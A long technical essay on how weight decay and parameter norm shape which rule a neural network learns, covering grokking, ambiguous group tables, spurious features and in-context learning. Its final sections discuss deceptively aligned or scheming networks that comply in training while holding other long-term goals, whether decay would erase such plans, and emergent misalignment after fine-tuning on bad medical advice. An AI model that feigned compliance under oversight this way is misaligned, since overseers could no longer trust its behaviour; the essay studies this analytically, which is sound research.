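The proofs of the slow slide assume infinitely small steps. Real steps can overshoot, and gradient descent starts to oscillate when the loss's largest curvature in any direction reaches about 2/η, where η is the step size. Saether, Kolic and colleagues (2026), in *Does Weight Decay Enhance Training Stability?*, found that decay delays this stage but doesn't prevent it. In a fully connected network with η = 0.02, strong decay held the curvature at about 80, below the usual threshold of 100, but the loss still oscillated.

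AdamW can leave the zero-loss set much more abruptly. In the slingshot effect, a network has fit its training data, but then its training loss spikes and its norm jumps. The cause is easiest to follow with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is an example's margin. Once every margin is at least 1, the loss and its gradient are both exactly zero.

From then on, only decay moves the weights. Adam's running averages of the gradient and of its square both fade toward zero, the average of the square more slowly. Eventually decay shrinks the weights so far that some margin falls below 1, and a gradient reappears. Adam now divides it by an average that has almost vanished. With the usual settings, in which the averages keep 0.9 and 0.999 of their previous values at each step, the first update has size

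η(1 − 0.9)/√(1 − 0.999) ≈ 3.2η.

If the gradient keeps pointing the same way, the updates grow to about 6.6η after a dozen steps. They mostly enlarge the weights, because shrinking them lowered the margin. They push the network out of the zero-loss set toward higher norm. The network then fits the data again, and the cycle may repeat. Coupled decay doesn't produce this cycle, because the penalty keeps contributing to Adam's running averages and the network settles where the loss and penalty gradients cancel.

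Under cross-entropy the explanation fits less exactly because the gradient never vanishes, but the gradient can become small enough for similar spikes to occur. Some researchers have also reported slingshots without weight decay, which this mechanism can't explain. In small networks trained on sparse parity with AdamW, test loss tends to fall more during a slingshot than during ordinary training of the same length. Random jumps of the same size lower the loss almost as much, so the benefit may come from leaving a poor solution rather than from the jump's direction. In such runs, the network reaches a better solution through a sudden rise in norm, which the theory of a smooth slide doesn't predict.

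## Whether norm predicts which rule a network follows on unseen inputs

In most grokking experiments, only one natural rule fits the training data, so any network that generalizes will follow it. To test whether norm predicts which rule a network follows, researchers need training data that two rules fit perfectly and test inputs on which those rules give different answers. Ordinary held-out examples don't help, because both rules give the correct answers on them.

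In an ideal experiment, researchers would first work out which rule the architecture can carry out at a lower norm. They would then train many networks from the same starting points, with and without weight decay, and count how many follow each rule. If weight decay selects rules by their norm, the lower-norm rule should be more common among the networks trained with it.

Published experiments do not settle whether norm predicts which rule a network follows on unseen inputs. Some train every network with the same decay strength λ and measure the norm afterwards, which leaves open whether a low norm helped to select the rule or resulted from it. Others vary λ but report only how quickly the network generalizes. Comparing training with and without decay is more informative than comparing weak decay with strong decay. In Varma and colleagues' two-circuit model, λ cancels out of the competition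 between circuits, so weak and strong decay should favor the same rule.

### Two operations that share most of a table

Groups provide especially clean ambiguous data. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set, subject to a few laws. Examples include the integers modulo 97 under addition, and the rearrangements of five objects, combined by performing one after the other.

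The same 24 elements can form two different groups. Each element pairs a switch that is on or off with one of the twelve rearrangements of four objects that an even number of swaps can produce. In the group A4 × Z2, the rearrangements combine with each other and the switches combine separately. The group S4 works the same way, except that when the first element's switch is on, objects 1 and 2 trade names in the second element's rearrangement before the two rearrangements combine. The two groups give the same answer when the first switch is off or when trading the names makes no difference, which covers 336 of the 576 pairs. They give different answers on the other 240.

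Researchers trained networks with one hidden layer on all the pairs for which two such operations give the same result, then tested them on the remaining pairs.

| The two groups | Elements | Pairs that agree | What the networks learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| S5 and A5 × Z2 | 120 | 55% | S5 in about 4 of 100 networks, A5 × Z2 in about 6 |
| S4 and A4 × Z2 | 24 | 58% | S4 in 6.5% of 10,000 networks, A4 × Z2 in 0.5% |
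| Z48 × Z2 and a non-commutative variant | 96 | 75% | Only Z48 × Z2, if either |
| Z100 and Z50 × Z2 | 100 | 51% | Neither |

About 90 percent of the networks in the first experiment and 93 percent in the second fit every training pair but followed neither group's operation on the rest. They computed many different functions, most of which were not simple mixtures of the two groups. Yet when the researchers trained networks on a random 60 percent of the pairs where S5 and A5 × Z2 agree, the networks always got the other 40 percent right. An ordinary held-out test would therefore have shown perfect generalization without measuring what the networks do on pairs where the two groups disagree.

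In the first experiment, the difference between four and six networks is too small to show a preference. In the second, the preference for S4 is clear, at thirteen to one. In the third, the researchers suspected that networks favor Z48 × Z2 because it is commutative and therefore simpler, but they found no measure of group complexity that predicted the preferred group in every case.

### Norm, loss and the local learning coefficient

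For the 10,000 networks, the researchers recorded the final training loss, the norm and the local learning coefficient (LLC). The LLC describes how much room there is around a trained network for other parameter settings that do nearly as well. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby settings whose training loss is within ε of the network's own. For small ε, apart from logarithmic factors,

V(ε) ∝ ε^LLC.

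Each direction in which the loss curves upward like a parabola adds ½ to the LLC, because the width of the region in that direction is proportional to √ε. A flat direction adds nothing, so a low LLC means that the training data constrain the network in few directions.

Perfect fits with the same local learning coefficient (LLC) can have very different norms. In the two-parameter model where perfect fits satisfy w₁ + w₂ = 1, the loss around each fit curves upward in one direction and is flat in the other, so every perfect fit has an LLC of ½. The squared norm, however, is 0.5 at (0.5, 0.5) and 13 at (3, −2).

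In the experiment, networks that learned S4 tended to have a lower loss, a lower norm and a lower LLC. Those that learned A4 × Z2 tended to have a higher loss and LLC, though still lower than was typical of networks that learned neither. The final training loss was highly correlated with the LLC and moderately correlated with the norm, so the researchers concluded that they couldn't tell which measure, if any, explains the preference. Many networks that learned neither group also had a low loss and a low LLC, perhaps because they had learned some other simple function that nobody has identified.

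This study measured the norm afterwards and did not vary λ. Its results fit the claim that the rule with the lower norm is more common, but they show that the claim predicts little. Someone who knew that S4 takes less norm than A4 × Z2 would have correctly ranked how common the two are, but been wrong about what 93 percent of the networks do.

An attempt to predict the preferred group in advance did worse. The researchers used each group's irreducible representations, which are the smallest blocks of matrices that multiply the same way as the group's elements. They guessed that networks favor the group with the lower sum of dˢ, where d is the size of each block and s is some number above 2. With s = 2.5, this sum appears in a formula that Morwani and colleagues derived for the maximum margin on groups, so the guess is close to a prediction from norm. The blocks of S4 have sizes 1, 1, 2, 3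 and 3, for a sum of 38.8. A4 × Z2 has six blocks of size 1 and two of size 3, for a slightly lower sum of 37.2, yet networks learned it far less often. This shows how unreliable such predictions are outside the margin theory's assumptions. It doesn't refute the theory, which assumes training on the whole table and uses a different norm.

The rule a network ended up with depended heavily on its starting point, which would not happen if training simply found the lowest-norm fit. The researchers took networks that had already learned S5 from a random sample of its whole table and continued training them only on the pairs where S5 and A5 × Z2 agree. About 7 percent partly lost S5 while still answering every training pair correctly, and a few of those later recovered it. The rest kept S5, which only about 4 percent of networks had learned when trained from scratch on the same pairs.

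The researchers also added small random changes to the weights at various times and resumed training. The group a network would eventually learn became stable well before its outputs on the disputed pairs showed which group it was, though not at the very start. The final norm may therefore reflect an outcome that was settled much earlier. Networks that learned neither group often had outputs on the disputed pairs that were still changing late in training, so longer runs might have produced different percentages.

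A high norm doesn't imply a complicated function. According to an informal, second-hand report, another researcher has trained networks that grok and end with a very large norm but a small LLC. This is possible in principle because multiplying the weights entering a hidden unit by 10 and dividing the weights leaving it by 10 changes the norm but not the function or the LLC. If one incoming weight and one outgoing weight both start at 1, their squared norm rises from 2 to about 100. Weight decay removes such an imbalance over time, so large-norm solutions of this kind should persist only where decay is weak or absent.

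Experiments with strings of brackets show similar variety in transformers. A network can classify a string by checking whether it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, or whether the brackets nest properly. The string "())(" passes the first check and fails the second, so training data without such strings allow both rules. *Twin Studies of Factors in OOD Generalization* reports that LSTMs, an older type of network that reads its input one symbol at a time, consistently learn the nesting rule. Transformers learn different rules depending on their settings and on the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Differences between runs that vary only in their seed can't be due to λ.

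### A feature that is usually right

Low norm can also favor a rule that people would call wrong. A spurious feature predicts the answer in most of the training data but doesn't determine it. In photographs of birds, for instance, water in the background usually means a water bird. A network can rely on the background and memorize the exceptions. Sagawa and colleagues argued in 2020 that this combination may take a smaller norm than learning to recognize the bird.

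Suppose a linear classifier is trained on 1,000 photographs with labels y = 1 or y = −1. The bird in each photograph gives a feature with the value 0.1y, which is always correct but faint. The background gives a feature with the value y in 950 photographs and −y in the other 50. Each photograph also has a detail that no other photograph shares, with the value 2, which the classifier can use to memorize that photograph. Weak weight decay selects the weights with the smallest norm that give every photograph a margin of at least 1.

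| Classifier | Squared norm | New photograph, usual background | New photograph, unusual background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bird alone | 100 | right | right |
| Background, with 50 exceptions memorized | 51 | right | wrong |
| Lowest norm | 32.6 | right | wrong |

A classifier that uses only the bird needs a weight of 10 because the bird feature is faint. One that uses the background needs a weight of 1, plus a weight of size 1 on the unique detail of each exception. The lowest-norm classifier combines all of these, but the bird contributes only 0.33 to its score and the background 0.60, so it follows the background when the two conflict in a new photograph.

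The result depends on the classifier's ability to memorize. Without the unique details, a classifier that relied on the background couldn't fit the exceptions, and the lowest-norm fit would use the bird alone. The result also depends on the number of exceptions. With 100 instead of 50, memorizing them requires enough norm that the lowest-norm classifier narrowly gets new exceptions right. A feature's strength matters as well as its reliability, as in the earlier example with two features of unequal size.

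Nagarajan and colleagues made a related argument about margins, also in 2020. The norm needed to fit a data set grows with the number of examples, even when a fully reliable feature is available. A classifier can therefore keep its norm lower by using the spurious feature to fit the majority, so that its other weights have to fit only the small minority. In Varma and colleagues' account of modular addition, the same growth favors the general rule, but in Nagarajan and colleagues' argument the classifier has to memorize only the exceptions.

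Sagawa and colleagues supported their argument by varying network size. Enlarging a network beyond the size it needed to fit the data raised its error on the minority groups, even as its average error fell. This result is what the norm argument predicts, because larger networks can memorize examples with a smaller norm, but it doesn't test the effect of λ. Nagarajan and colleagues also showed that training for a finite time can produce a classifier that relies on a spurious feature the maximum-margin classifier ignores, so a network that uses such a feature hasn't necessarily found a low-norm solution.

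### Copying from the context or recalling from memory

The most direct test of λ involves transformers that can label an image in two ways. They can find a similar image earlier in the input and copy its label, a simple form of in-context learning, or they can recall a memorized label from their weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) built training data on which both methods work.

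Each input consisted of eight labeled images of handwritten characters, followed by one more image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the last image, so the network could copy the label from those. Each character also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorize it. To see which method a network used, Singh and colleagues tested it on inputs where they had randomly relabeled two characters as 0 and 1. Memorized labels don't help there, and guessing gives 50 percent accuracy. They also tested inputs in which the last character didn't appear among the eight, where only memorized labels help.

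Without regularization, in-context learning appeared first and then slowly disappeared, while the training loss kept falling and the network gradually got better at answering from memory. This is almost the reverse of grokking, since the network moved from the more flexible method to the less flexible one. The runs lasted up to 50 million steps, while those in an earlier study had ended too soon to show the decline.

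Singh and colleagues then added a penalty on the squared weights to the loss. As they raised its coefficient toward 0.0001, in-context learning declined less, until it didn't decline at all during the runs. Memorized answers faded instead. Singh and colleagues inferred that copying requires a smaller weight norm than memorizing the labels. Above 0.0001, in-context learning faded again, but memorized answers didn't replace it, so the penalty was probably too strong for the network to do either well.

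This experiment varies λ, includes runs without decay, and uses test inputs that distinguish the two rules, so it is the best evidence among the transformer studies that weight decay can change which rule a network ends up with. It doesn't establish that total norm is the reason. Singh and colleagues inferred the relative norms from the effect of the penalty, and didn't measure the smallest norm a network needs to follow each rule. They also ran each setting with only two random seeds.

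A further experiment suggests that where decay is applied matters more than the total amount. In-context learning did not fade when decay was applied to the fully connected layers or to the component that encodes the images, but it did fade when decay was applied only to the attention layers. Earlier work had found that transformers store memorized facts mainly in the fully connected layers, so decay there weakens memorization, the competing method. Wider networks also kept in-context learning for longer, even though extra width didn't consistently improve in-context learning when it was the only method that worked. Singh and colleagues took this as evidence that in-context learning and memorization compete for limited space in the network.

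In a simpler model, decay can have the opposite effect. *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization* (2024) analyzes a small network in which one attention parameter controls in-context learning. Without decay, that parameter keeps growing, ever more slowly, and in-context learning never fades. When decay is applied to the parameter, in-context learning can fade once the network has memorized the data well enough. By then the loss is small and does little to keep the parameter large, so decay shrinks it. To predict whether decay protects or destroys copying, we therefore need to know which parameters it shrinks and how well the network can memorize, not just which rule has lower norm.

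### Two grammars for the same sentences

Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained transformers to turn English statements into questions, such as "The dog is asleep" into "Is the dog asleep?" Two rules fit this example. One moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the other moves the auxiliary of the main clause, which requires knowing how the sentence breaks into clauses. The rules agree on every training sentence but differ on "The dog that has barked is asleep." The first rule gives "Has the dog that barked is asleep?", and the second gives "Is the dog that has barked asleep?", which is correct.

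The networks fit the training sentences within about 10,000 steps but at first did badly on sentences where the rules give different answers. Over 300,000 steps, many switched to the rule based on clauses. Averaged over seeds, accuracy on the test sentences reached about 80 percent in settings where earlier studies had reported less than 20. Most networks of intermediate depth switched, while very shallow and very deep ones rarely or never did.

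Murty and colleagues measured the norm every 3,000 steps and found that it grew in every network they tracked, including those that switched rules, so the switch didn't coincide with a fall in norm. The shallow networks had the largest norm relative to their number of layers and never learned the rule based on clauses. But norm didn't predict the best depth, because the deepest networks failed too. A different measure, which estimates how closely a network's internal computation follows a tree of phrases, was highest at the depth that worked best.

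This result, which comes from measuring the norm afterwards, is evidence against using the raw norm as a predictor, but only weak evidence against the idea that training favors rules a network can represent with a small norm. Training with cross-entropy loss can increase the margin for a given norm even as the norm grows. The smallest norm needed to represent a rule also depends on the network's depth, so comparing norms across depths doesn't show which rule needs the smaller norm at any one depth. Runs at a single depth with several values of λ would be more informative, but Murty and colleagues don't report any.

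*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) emphasizes the role of training data in networks' preference for hierarchical rules, which earlier studies had attributed to the architecture or the training objective. If the content of the data can move a network from one rule to the other, norm alone can't predict the rule. But changing the data can also change how large a norm each rule needs, so the two explanations are compatible.

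### Two-step reasoning

Someone who knows that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964 can work out when Barack's wife was born. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained an eight-layer transformer on invented facts of this kind. The training data included all 40,000 facts, 20 for each of 2,000 entities. It also included many two-step questions with their answers, but none of these questions used any fact from a reserved set of 2,000.

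After 14,000 steps, the network fit its training data but correctly answered at most 9.2 percent of new two-step questions about the ordinary facts. After about 50 times as many steps, it answered nearly all of them correctly. Its accuracy on two-step questions about the reserved facts stayed at zero even after two million steps, so the rule it had grokked was not the one the researchers had in mind.

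Wang and colleagues found out why by tracing the network's computation. The lower layers look up the first fact and identify the connecting entity, Michelle in the example. The upper layers then look up the second fact. Because the lower and upper layers have separate parameters, the network needs a second copy of every fact it uses in the second step. No training example uses a reserved fact in the second step, so the upper layers never store it.

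Wang and colleagues explain the grokking itself through circuit efficiency, using the number of stored facts as a rough measure of norm. In the run described here, the training set had 7.2 two-step answers for every ordinary single fact, or about 274,000 in all. Memorizing everything means storing about 314,000 items, whereas the general circuit stores two copies of the single facts, at most 80,000 items. The same reasoning also predicts the failure. Copying the 2,000 reserved facts into the upper layers would add to the norm without lowering the training loss, so weight decay would remove any such copies.

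Two comparisons support this explanation. Wang and colleagues made the first four layers share their parameters with the last four, so that one copy of each fact could serve both steps. The network then learned to combine the reserved facts, though much more slowly than the ordinary ones. They also trained the original architecture to compare two entities, for example by age. The network can look up both ages at once in the same layers, so it needs only one copy of each fact, and it generalized to the reserved facts.

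Wang and colleagues varied the strength of weight decay, λ, and found that the network generalized sooner on the ordinary facts with stronger decay and later with weaker decay. They report this result only for ordinary facts, so it shows that decay affects the delay before generalization but leaves open whether decay changes the rule the network learns. Changing the architecture did alter the rule, as one would expect if the architecture determines how large a weight norm each rule requires.

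He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, repeated the task with transformers whose layers share parameters, and confirmed that such networks can learn to combine reserved facts. Learning this took about a million training steps, ten times as long as fitting the training data. They then taught the trained networks 2,000 new facts. The networks could often use a new fact in the first step of a question, but failed when they needed one in the second step, even though they had correctly identified the connecting entity. So even sharing the layers didn't produce a rule that applies to every fact the network knows.

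He and colleagues also trained networks that answer the original test questions well by another method. They added training questions that used the reserved facts as the second step but not the first. Accuracy on the test combinations rose late in training, as in ordinary grokking, but the networks didn't reach their answers by first identifying the connecting entity. After learning the new facts, these networks couldn't combine them with old ones at all. When the added questions used the reserved facts in both positions, the networks learned to identify the connecting entity within 300,000 steps. These comparisons varied the training data, not λ. They show that even a test designed to distinguish two rules can fail to detect a third.

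### Inputs far from all the training data

On inputs unlike anything in the training data, a network may not follow any of the candidate rules. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that as inputs become less familiar, predictions often drift toward a constant close to the best guess the network could make without seeing the input. For a classifier trained on 90 percent cats and 10 percent dogs, that guess would be a 90 percent probability of cat.

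The tests covered eight data sets of images and text, three loss functions, and both transformers and convolutional networks (a standard type of image classifier). A small separate model was trained to tell each set of inputs apart from the training data, as a measure of how unfamiliar the inputs were. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the predictions came to the constant. Smaller outputs alone can't explain the drift, because networks trained to predict both a value and its variance gave a larger variance on unfamiliar inputs. The pattern had exceptions, including inputs deliberately altered to fool the network.

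The explanation is that the weight matrices in the networks Kang and colleagues examined are close to low rank, meaning they respond mainly to a few directions. The internal signals from familiar inputs lie mostly along those directions. Signals from unfamiliar inputs align less with them, so they shrink as they pass through the layers. If a layer responds to only one direction, a signal 80 degrees away from it produces 17 percent of the response that an aligned signal of the same length would. The output then depends mostly on the bias terms, which are the same for every input.

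Kang and colleagues link this to norm through the theory of margins. They consider deep ReLU networks without bias terms, trained by gradient flow until they approach a solution whose norm is low for its margin. In sufficiently deep and wide networks, each layer of such a solution is close to rank one, so the output is small if the input's representation at any layer is poorly aligned with that layer's main direction. If the last layer is given a bias, the sign of that bias depends on the labels of the training examples with the smallest margin. For example, the bias is positive when two thirds of those examples are positive. It approximates the best constant prediction only if those examples have about the same mix of labels as the whole training set.

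This is indirect evidence about weight decay, because the theory relies on gradient flow's preference for large margins without decay, and the main experiments vary the inputs rather than λ. The experiments also measure the size of the internal signals, not the norm of the parameters. Stronger decay should increase the drift if it further lowers the rank of the layers, but that prediction needs a separate test.

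The drift toward a constant concerns high-dimensional inputs that point in unfamiliar directions, not inputs that are far from the training data only because they are large. In a ReLU network without bias terms, doubling an input doubles the output, so enlarging an input doesn't move the output toward a constant. The theory excludes this case by limiting the length of the inputs. Hanin's minimum-norm networks with a single input variable also continue in a straight line beyond their data, and the line is usually not flat.

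A network's behavior after drifting depends on the loss its designers chose. Kang and colleagues trained networks on a ten-class task in which a correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored −4 and declining to answer scored 0. A network that predicted the reward of each option drifted toward the average rewards, which are −3.5 for naming any class and 0 for declining, so it declined more often as the images became noisier. A standard classifier for the same images drifted toward the class frequencies and almost never declined.

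## Whether low norm favors particular goals

CoinRun is a video game in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, so moving right and reaching the coin earned the same reward, and the agent learned to move right. This is the same ambiguity as between two rules that fit the same training data, except that the candidates are now goals. The argument that weight decay influences the outcome has four steps:

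1. Goals that produce the same behavior in training can produce different behavior elsewhere.
2. A network's parameters must encode whatever makes it pursue one goal instead of another, and some goals take more norm to encode than others.
3. Weight decay penalizes norm.
4. So among networks that do equally well in training, weight decay favors those whose goals take the least norm.

Weight decay favors a lower-norm goal only if the networks fit the training data almost equally well. A goal that saves 100 units of squared norm lowers the penalty by 50λ, which is 0.005 for λ = 0.0001. If pursuing that goal raises the training loss by more than 0.005, the higher-norm goal has the lower total loss. Training must also last long enough for decay to have much effect, and some pretraining runs last only about as long as decay takes to halve an unused weight. Even if both conditions hold, the argument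 doesn't show which goal requires the least norm, and people who accept something like it have reached very different conclusions.

### Which goal takes the least norm

Most of this debate concerns simplicity rather than norm. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) measures simplicity by the length of the code needed to specify an algorithm in a network's weights. Applying its conclusions to weight decay requires assuming that algorithms with shorter code need a lower weight norm, which Musat proved only for the lowest-norm networks of a special kind.

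One result that Hubinger cites is more relevant to norm. Mingard and colleagues compared how often gradient descent finds a given function with how often random Gaussian weights produce it, counting only weights that fit the training data. The two probabilities were similar. This doesn't necessarily show a preference for low norm, even though a Gaussian gives small weights more probability, because random sampling favors functions that many networks compute, and those needn't be the ones with the lowest norm.

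The best argument that low norm favors the intended goal starts from pretraining. A language model learns from text what instructions mean and what people object to, before anyone trains it to act on instructions. Later training then only has to connect this knowledge to the model's behavior, which may take only a small change in the weights. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton expects pretraining to remain important, followed by training to follow directions within ethical limits. The low-norm argument also assumes that the necessary change in the weights is small.

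An experiment in the game CoinRun offers some support for this view. According to a commenter on an essay about such arguments, Langosco and colleagues found that moving the coin to random places in just a couple of percent of training episodes was enough to make the agent seek it. Many stranger goals would also have fit those episodes, such as moving right except in levels with certain layouts, but the agent learned the intended one. The stranger goals presumably require a larger weight norm, though the experiment didn't measure this.

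Before that change, the same agent had learned a crude proxy, something that merely accompanied success in training. In another example from Hubinger, a network learns to separate blue shapes of one kind from red shapes of another. When the colors are swapped, it always classifies by color. A proxy like this can require little norm if the training data contain few exceptions to it, as with the background in the bird photographs.

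Hubinger assumes training is varied enough to rule out every crude proxy for the intended goal. He then compares three kinds of network that all behave perfectly in training. He assumes all three need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so they differ only in what they must specify about their goal.

| Network | What the weights specify about the goal | Extra reasoning at run time |
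|---|---|---|
| Internally aligned | The whole training goal | None |
| Corrigibly aligned | Where to find the training goal in the network's knowledge of the world | A little |
| Deceptively aligned | Any long-term goal | Why to comply for now, and what compliance requires |

A deceptively aligned network behaves well in training because doing so serves some other goal later. Hubinger argues that the simplest long-term goal takes the same amount of code to specify however complicated the training goal is, so that when the training goal is complicated enough, the deceptive network has the shortest code. He counts it as a disadvantage that this network must do more reasoning each time it runs, but he expects the disadvantage to be small because developers keep building larger models that can do more computation.

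Weight decay doesn't penalize computation at run time, so it would seem to favor the deceptive network even more strongly than Hubinger's argument does. But to comply, that network must pick out the training goal from everything it knows. Hubinger answers that it does this while running, so the result is in its temporary activations, not its weights. This adds no norm only if weights already needed for other tasks can do the reasoning. If they can't, the deceptive network needs much the same pointer to the training goal as the corrigible network, plus a goal of its own. Hubinger leaves open how many bits separate the alternatives, and he doesn't compare their norms.

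Hubinger's case for simplicity also applies only if similar training runs end at similar solutions. He leans slightly toward thinking they do, citing grokking in support. The experiments on pairs of group operations are evidence against this view, since the starting weights strongly affected which operation a network learned. He has a separate argument for deception if similar runs end at different solutions, but it depends on which changes improve performance fastest, not on norm.

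### Counting goals

Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) raises a similar concern with a counting argument. A network that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal to earn high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, so there are in a sense more possible schemers. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) points out that such arguments hold only if there is no strong reason to expect the rarer outcome. A preference for low norm could be such a reason, because it makes some networks more likely than others.

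Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody of the counting argument. Suppose a network trains on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two four-digit numbers. Each of the other 99,999,008 additions could receive any of 19,999 possible answers without changing the training accuracy, so nearly all functions that fit the data are wrong almost everywhere else. The counting argument implies that training should always produce one of these functions, yet trained networks generalize. They also cite an experiment in which networks were deliberately trained to do badly on new data. These networks fit the training set almost perfectly, had test accuracy close to chance, and were often near the good solutions in parameter space. Networks that fit the training data but generalize badly therefore exist, but ordinary training doesn't produce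 them.

This defeats an argument that treats all functions as equally likely, but not one that weights them by norm. In modular addition with enough data, for example, a preference for low norm correctly predicts generalization. Several commenters on the essay made the corresponding point about simplicity. But an argument for deception that weights functions by norm needs evidence that deceptive networks require less norm than honest ones, and counting possible goals can't provide that evidence.

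Belrose and Pope also parody the argument from simplicity. A network that gives a constant answer to everything outside its training set seems simpler than one that generalizes, but training doesn't produce it. This is probably because such a network needs some way to tell training inputs from all others, which also takes parameters. A schemer with separate rules for training and deployment needs a comparable detector. Hubinger's deceptive network instead applies a single goal to both situations and reaches different conclusions, so it needs to be able to recognize its situation, an ability it may already have for other reasons.

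Belrose and Pope's more basic objection is to the idea that a goal is a separate component that could be swapped without changing the rest of the network. A network that could pursue any goal equally well would have to keep information its current goal doesn't need, which a specialized network could leave out. They don't make this argument in terms of norm, but if weight decay penalizes unneeded information, it should disfavor such a design. On their view, attributing a goal to a network is a way of describing patterns in its behavior, and those patterns come mainly from the training data. Low norm would then not generally favor either honest or deceptive goals, though it could affect which patterns carry over to new situations.

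They do think other tendencies of neural networks make scheming less likely. One is the tendency to learn functions whose outputs change little when the input changes little, whereas a schemer must change its behavior sharply in response to subtle signs that it could escape. They put the probability of spontaneous scheming at perhaps 0.1 percent or less, but this is a judgment that they don't support with any measurement of norm.

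Here, a goal means what a network's behavior consistently brings about, so the comparison should use the norm of the whole network. Storing a description of a goal might require little weight norm even if pursuing the goal requires a lot, and comparing only the stored descriptions would miss this.

### The fate of behavior that training never uses

Weight decay might also remove hidden goals for another reason. If a behavior never occurs in training and has parameters of its own, decay should gradually erase it, because the training loss does nothing to maintain those parameters.

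Suppose a model has two inputs, x and z, where z is zero throughout training and the target equals x. If the output is w₁x + w₂z, training keeps w₁ near 1. The loss gradient for w₂ is always zero, so weight decay shrinks w₂ exponentially and the response to z disappears. If the output is instead w(x + z), training keeps w near 1, so the model responds to z as strongly as to x, however long decay acts. If the output is w₁(x + z) + w₂z, the response to z is w₁ + w₂. A response that starts at 1.5 falls to about 1 as w₂ decays, and stays there.

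Large networks provide examples of both outcomes. In modular addition, the remains of the memorized table disappeared during cleanup because the general circuit had made them unnecessary. Hubinger expects old proxies to disappear too once a better circuit controls behavior. But the addition network's answers to pairs outside its training set also had no effect on the training loss, and weight decay left them intact because the same parameters produced the answers to the training pairs. If weight decay removed everything that didn't affect the training loss, networks trained with it could never generalize.

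Weight decay therefore won't necessarily remove a deceptive network's plans for after deployment. Given enough time, it would remove a separate circuit that became active only then. But it wouldn't remove a plan that the network works out when needed, using abilities it also uses in training. Planning, understanding people and recognizing a test can all be useful there.

In Hubinger's account, a deceptively aligned network earns the same reward whether its ultimate goal is coins or stamps, so the loss doesn't push training to change that goal. He notes an exception for "regularization updates", which include weight decay. But the network complies in training because of its goal, so deleting the goal outright would make the network perform worse. Decay could instead move the network toward another long-term goal that takes less norm, or toward following the training goal directly, if that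 takes less norm and the loss doesn't rise along the way. The outcome depends on how much norm each option takes, so the exception alone doesn't show that weight decay removes deception.

### Bad medical advice and general misalignment

Researchers have compared the norms of two language model solutions that differ in something like a goal. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported on safety-trained models that were then trained further, or fine-tuned, on the single narrow task of writing insecure code. The models also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect they called emergent misalignment.

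In *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. It then gave misaligned answers to about 40 percent of general questions, and they asked why it hadn't learned only the narrow task. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't confine the misalignment to medical advice. The model became broadly misaligned even when only a sixth of the data was bad, and when they added enough good advice to prevent this, it hardly learned to give bad medical advice either.

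They succeeded by adding a penalty on changes in the model's output probabilities for questions outside medicine.

| Training data and penalty | Bad answers to medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice alone | About 60% | About 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a penalty on changes elsewhere | Up to 65% | 0% |

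A narrow solution therefore existed, but ordinary training didn't reach it. To find out why, Turner and colleagues compared the two solutions in three small add-ons to the model: a steering vector, a rank-1 low-rank adapter (LoRA) and a rank-32 LoRA. A steering vector is a single vector added to the model's internal signals. A LoRA leaves a pretrained weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns a change BA, where A and B are much smaller matrices and the rank is the number of columns in B.

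They then multiplied each learned change by a range of factors and measured the training loss at each resulting norm. The narrow solutions usually needed a larger norm to reach their lowest loss, which was still higher than that of the general solutions. When they added random noise, the narrow solutions also got worse faster. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow solution turned into the general one.

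This resembles circuit efficiency in modular addition, with general misalignment corresponding to the more efficient circuit. But the general solution also had the lower loss, so gradient descent could move toward it without any preference for low norm. The reversion after the penalty was removed fits either explanation. Scaling the weights after training measures efficiency but doesn't show what training would have produced under a different weight decay, and Turner and colleagues didn't vary λ.

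In a discussion of the results, a member of the team suggested that the general solution might have a lower loss because a narrowly misaligned model must first classify each question as medical or not, and cross-entropy heavily penalizes even rare errors in that step. Suppose the general model always gives the expected bad answer a probability of 0.6, for an average loss of 0.51. Suppose the narrow model gives it 0.8 on 95 percent of questions but only 0.001 on the rest. The narrow model's average probability is higher, at 0.76, but its loss is also higher, at 0.56.

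A critic replied that language models can easily recognize medical questions, so such failures should be rare, and the team hadn't yet tested the idea. Another commenter noted that GPT-4o had written all the bad advice under one short instruction to be subtly harmful. A model could reproduce such data by adopting the general instruction, and that may well be easier than learning when to apply it.

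### Norm from zero and norm from the pretrained weights

The norm in these experiments isn't the norm that appears in theories of grokking. If w₀ is the pretrained parameter vector and Δ is the change from fine-tuning, Turner and colleagues measured the size of Δ. Weight decay on the full set of parameters penalizes

‖w₀ + Δ‖² = ‖w₀‖² + 2w₀·Δ + ‖Δ‖².

The middle term can matter far more than the size of the change. Suppose the pretrained weights w₀ have norm 100. A change of length 1 at right angles to w₀ gives a squared norm of 10,001. A change of length 2 that points slightly back toward zero, with a cosine of −0.1, gives 9,964. The second change moves the network farther from the pretrained weights but gives it a lower norm than the first.

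With a low-rank adapter, W₀ is fixed and decay acts only on A and B, so it pulls the model back toward its pretrained state. In full fine-tuning, decay pulls all the parameters toward zero, even if this erases something the model learned in pretraining. A finding that general misalignment requires only a small Δ therefore supports a prediction about decay on adapters, but not about decay during pretraining or full fine-tuning.

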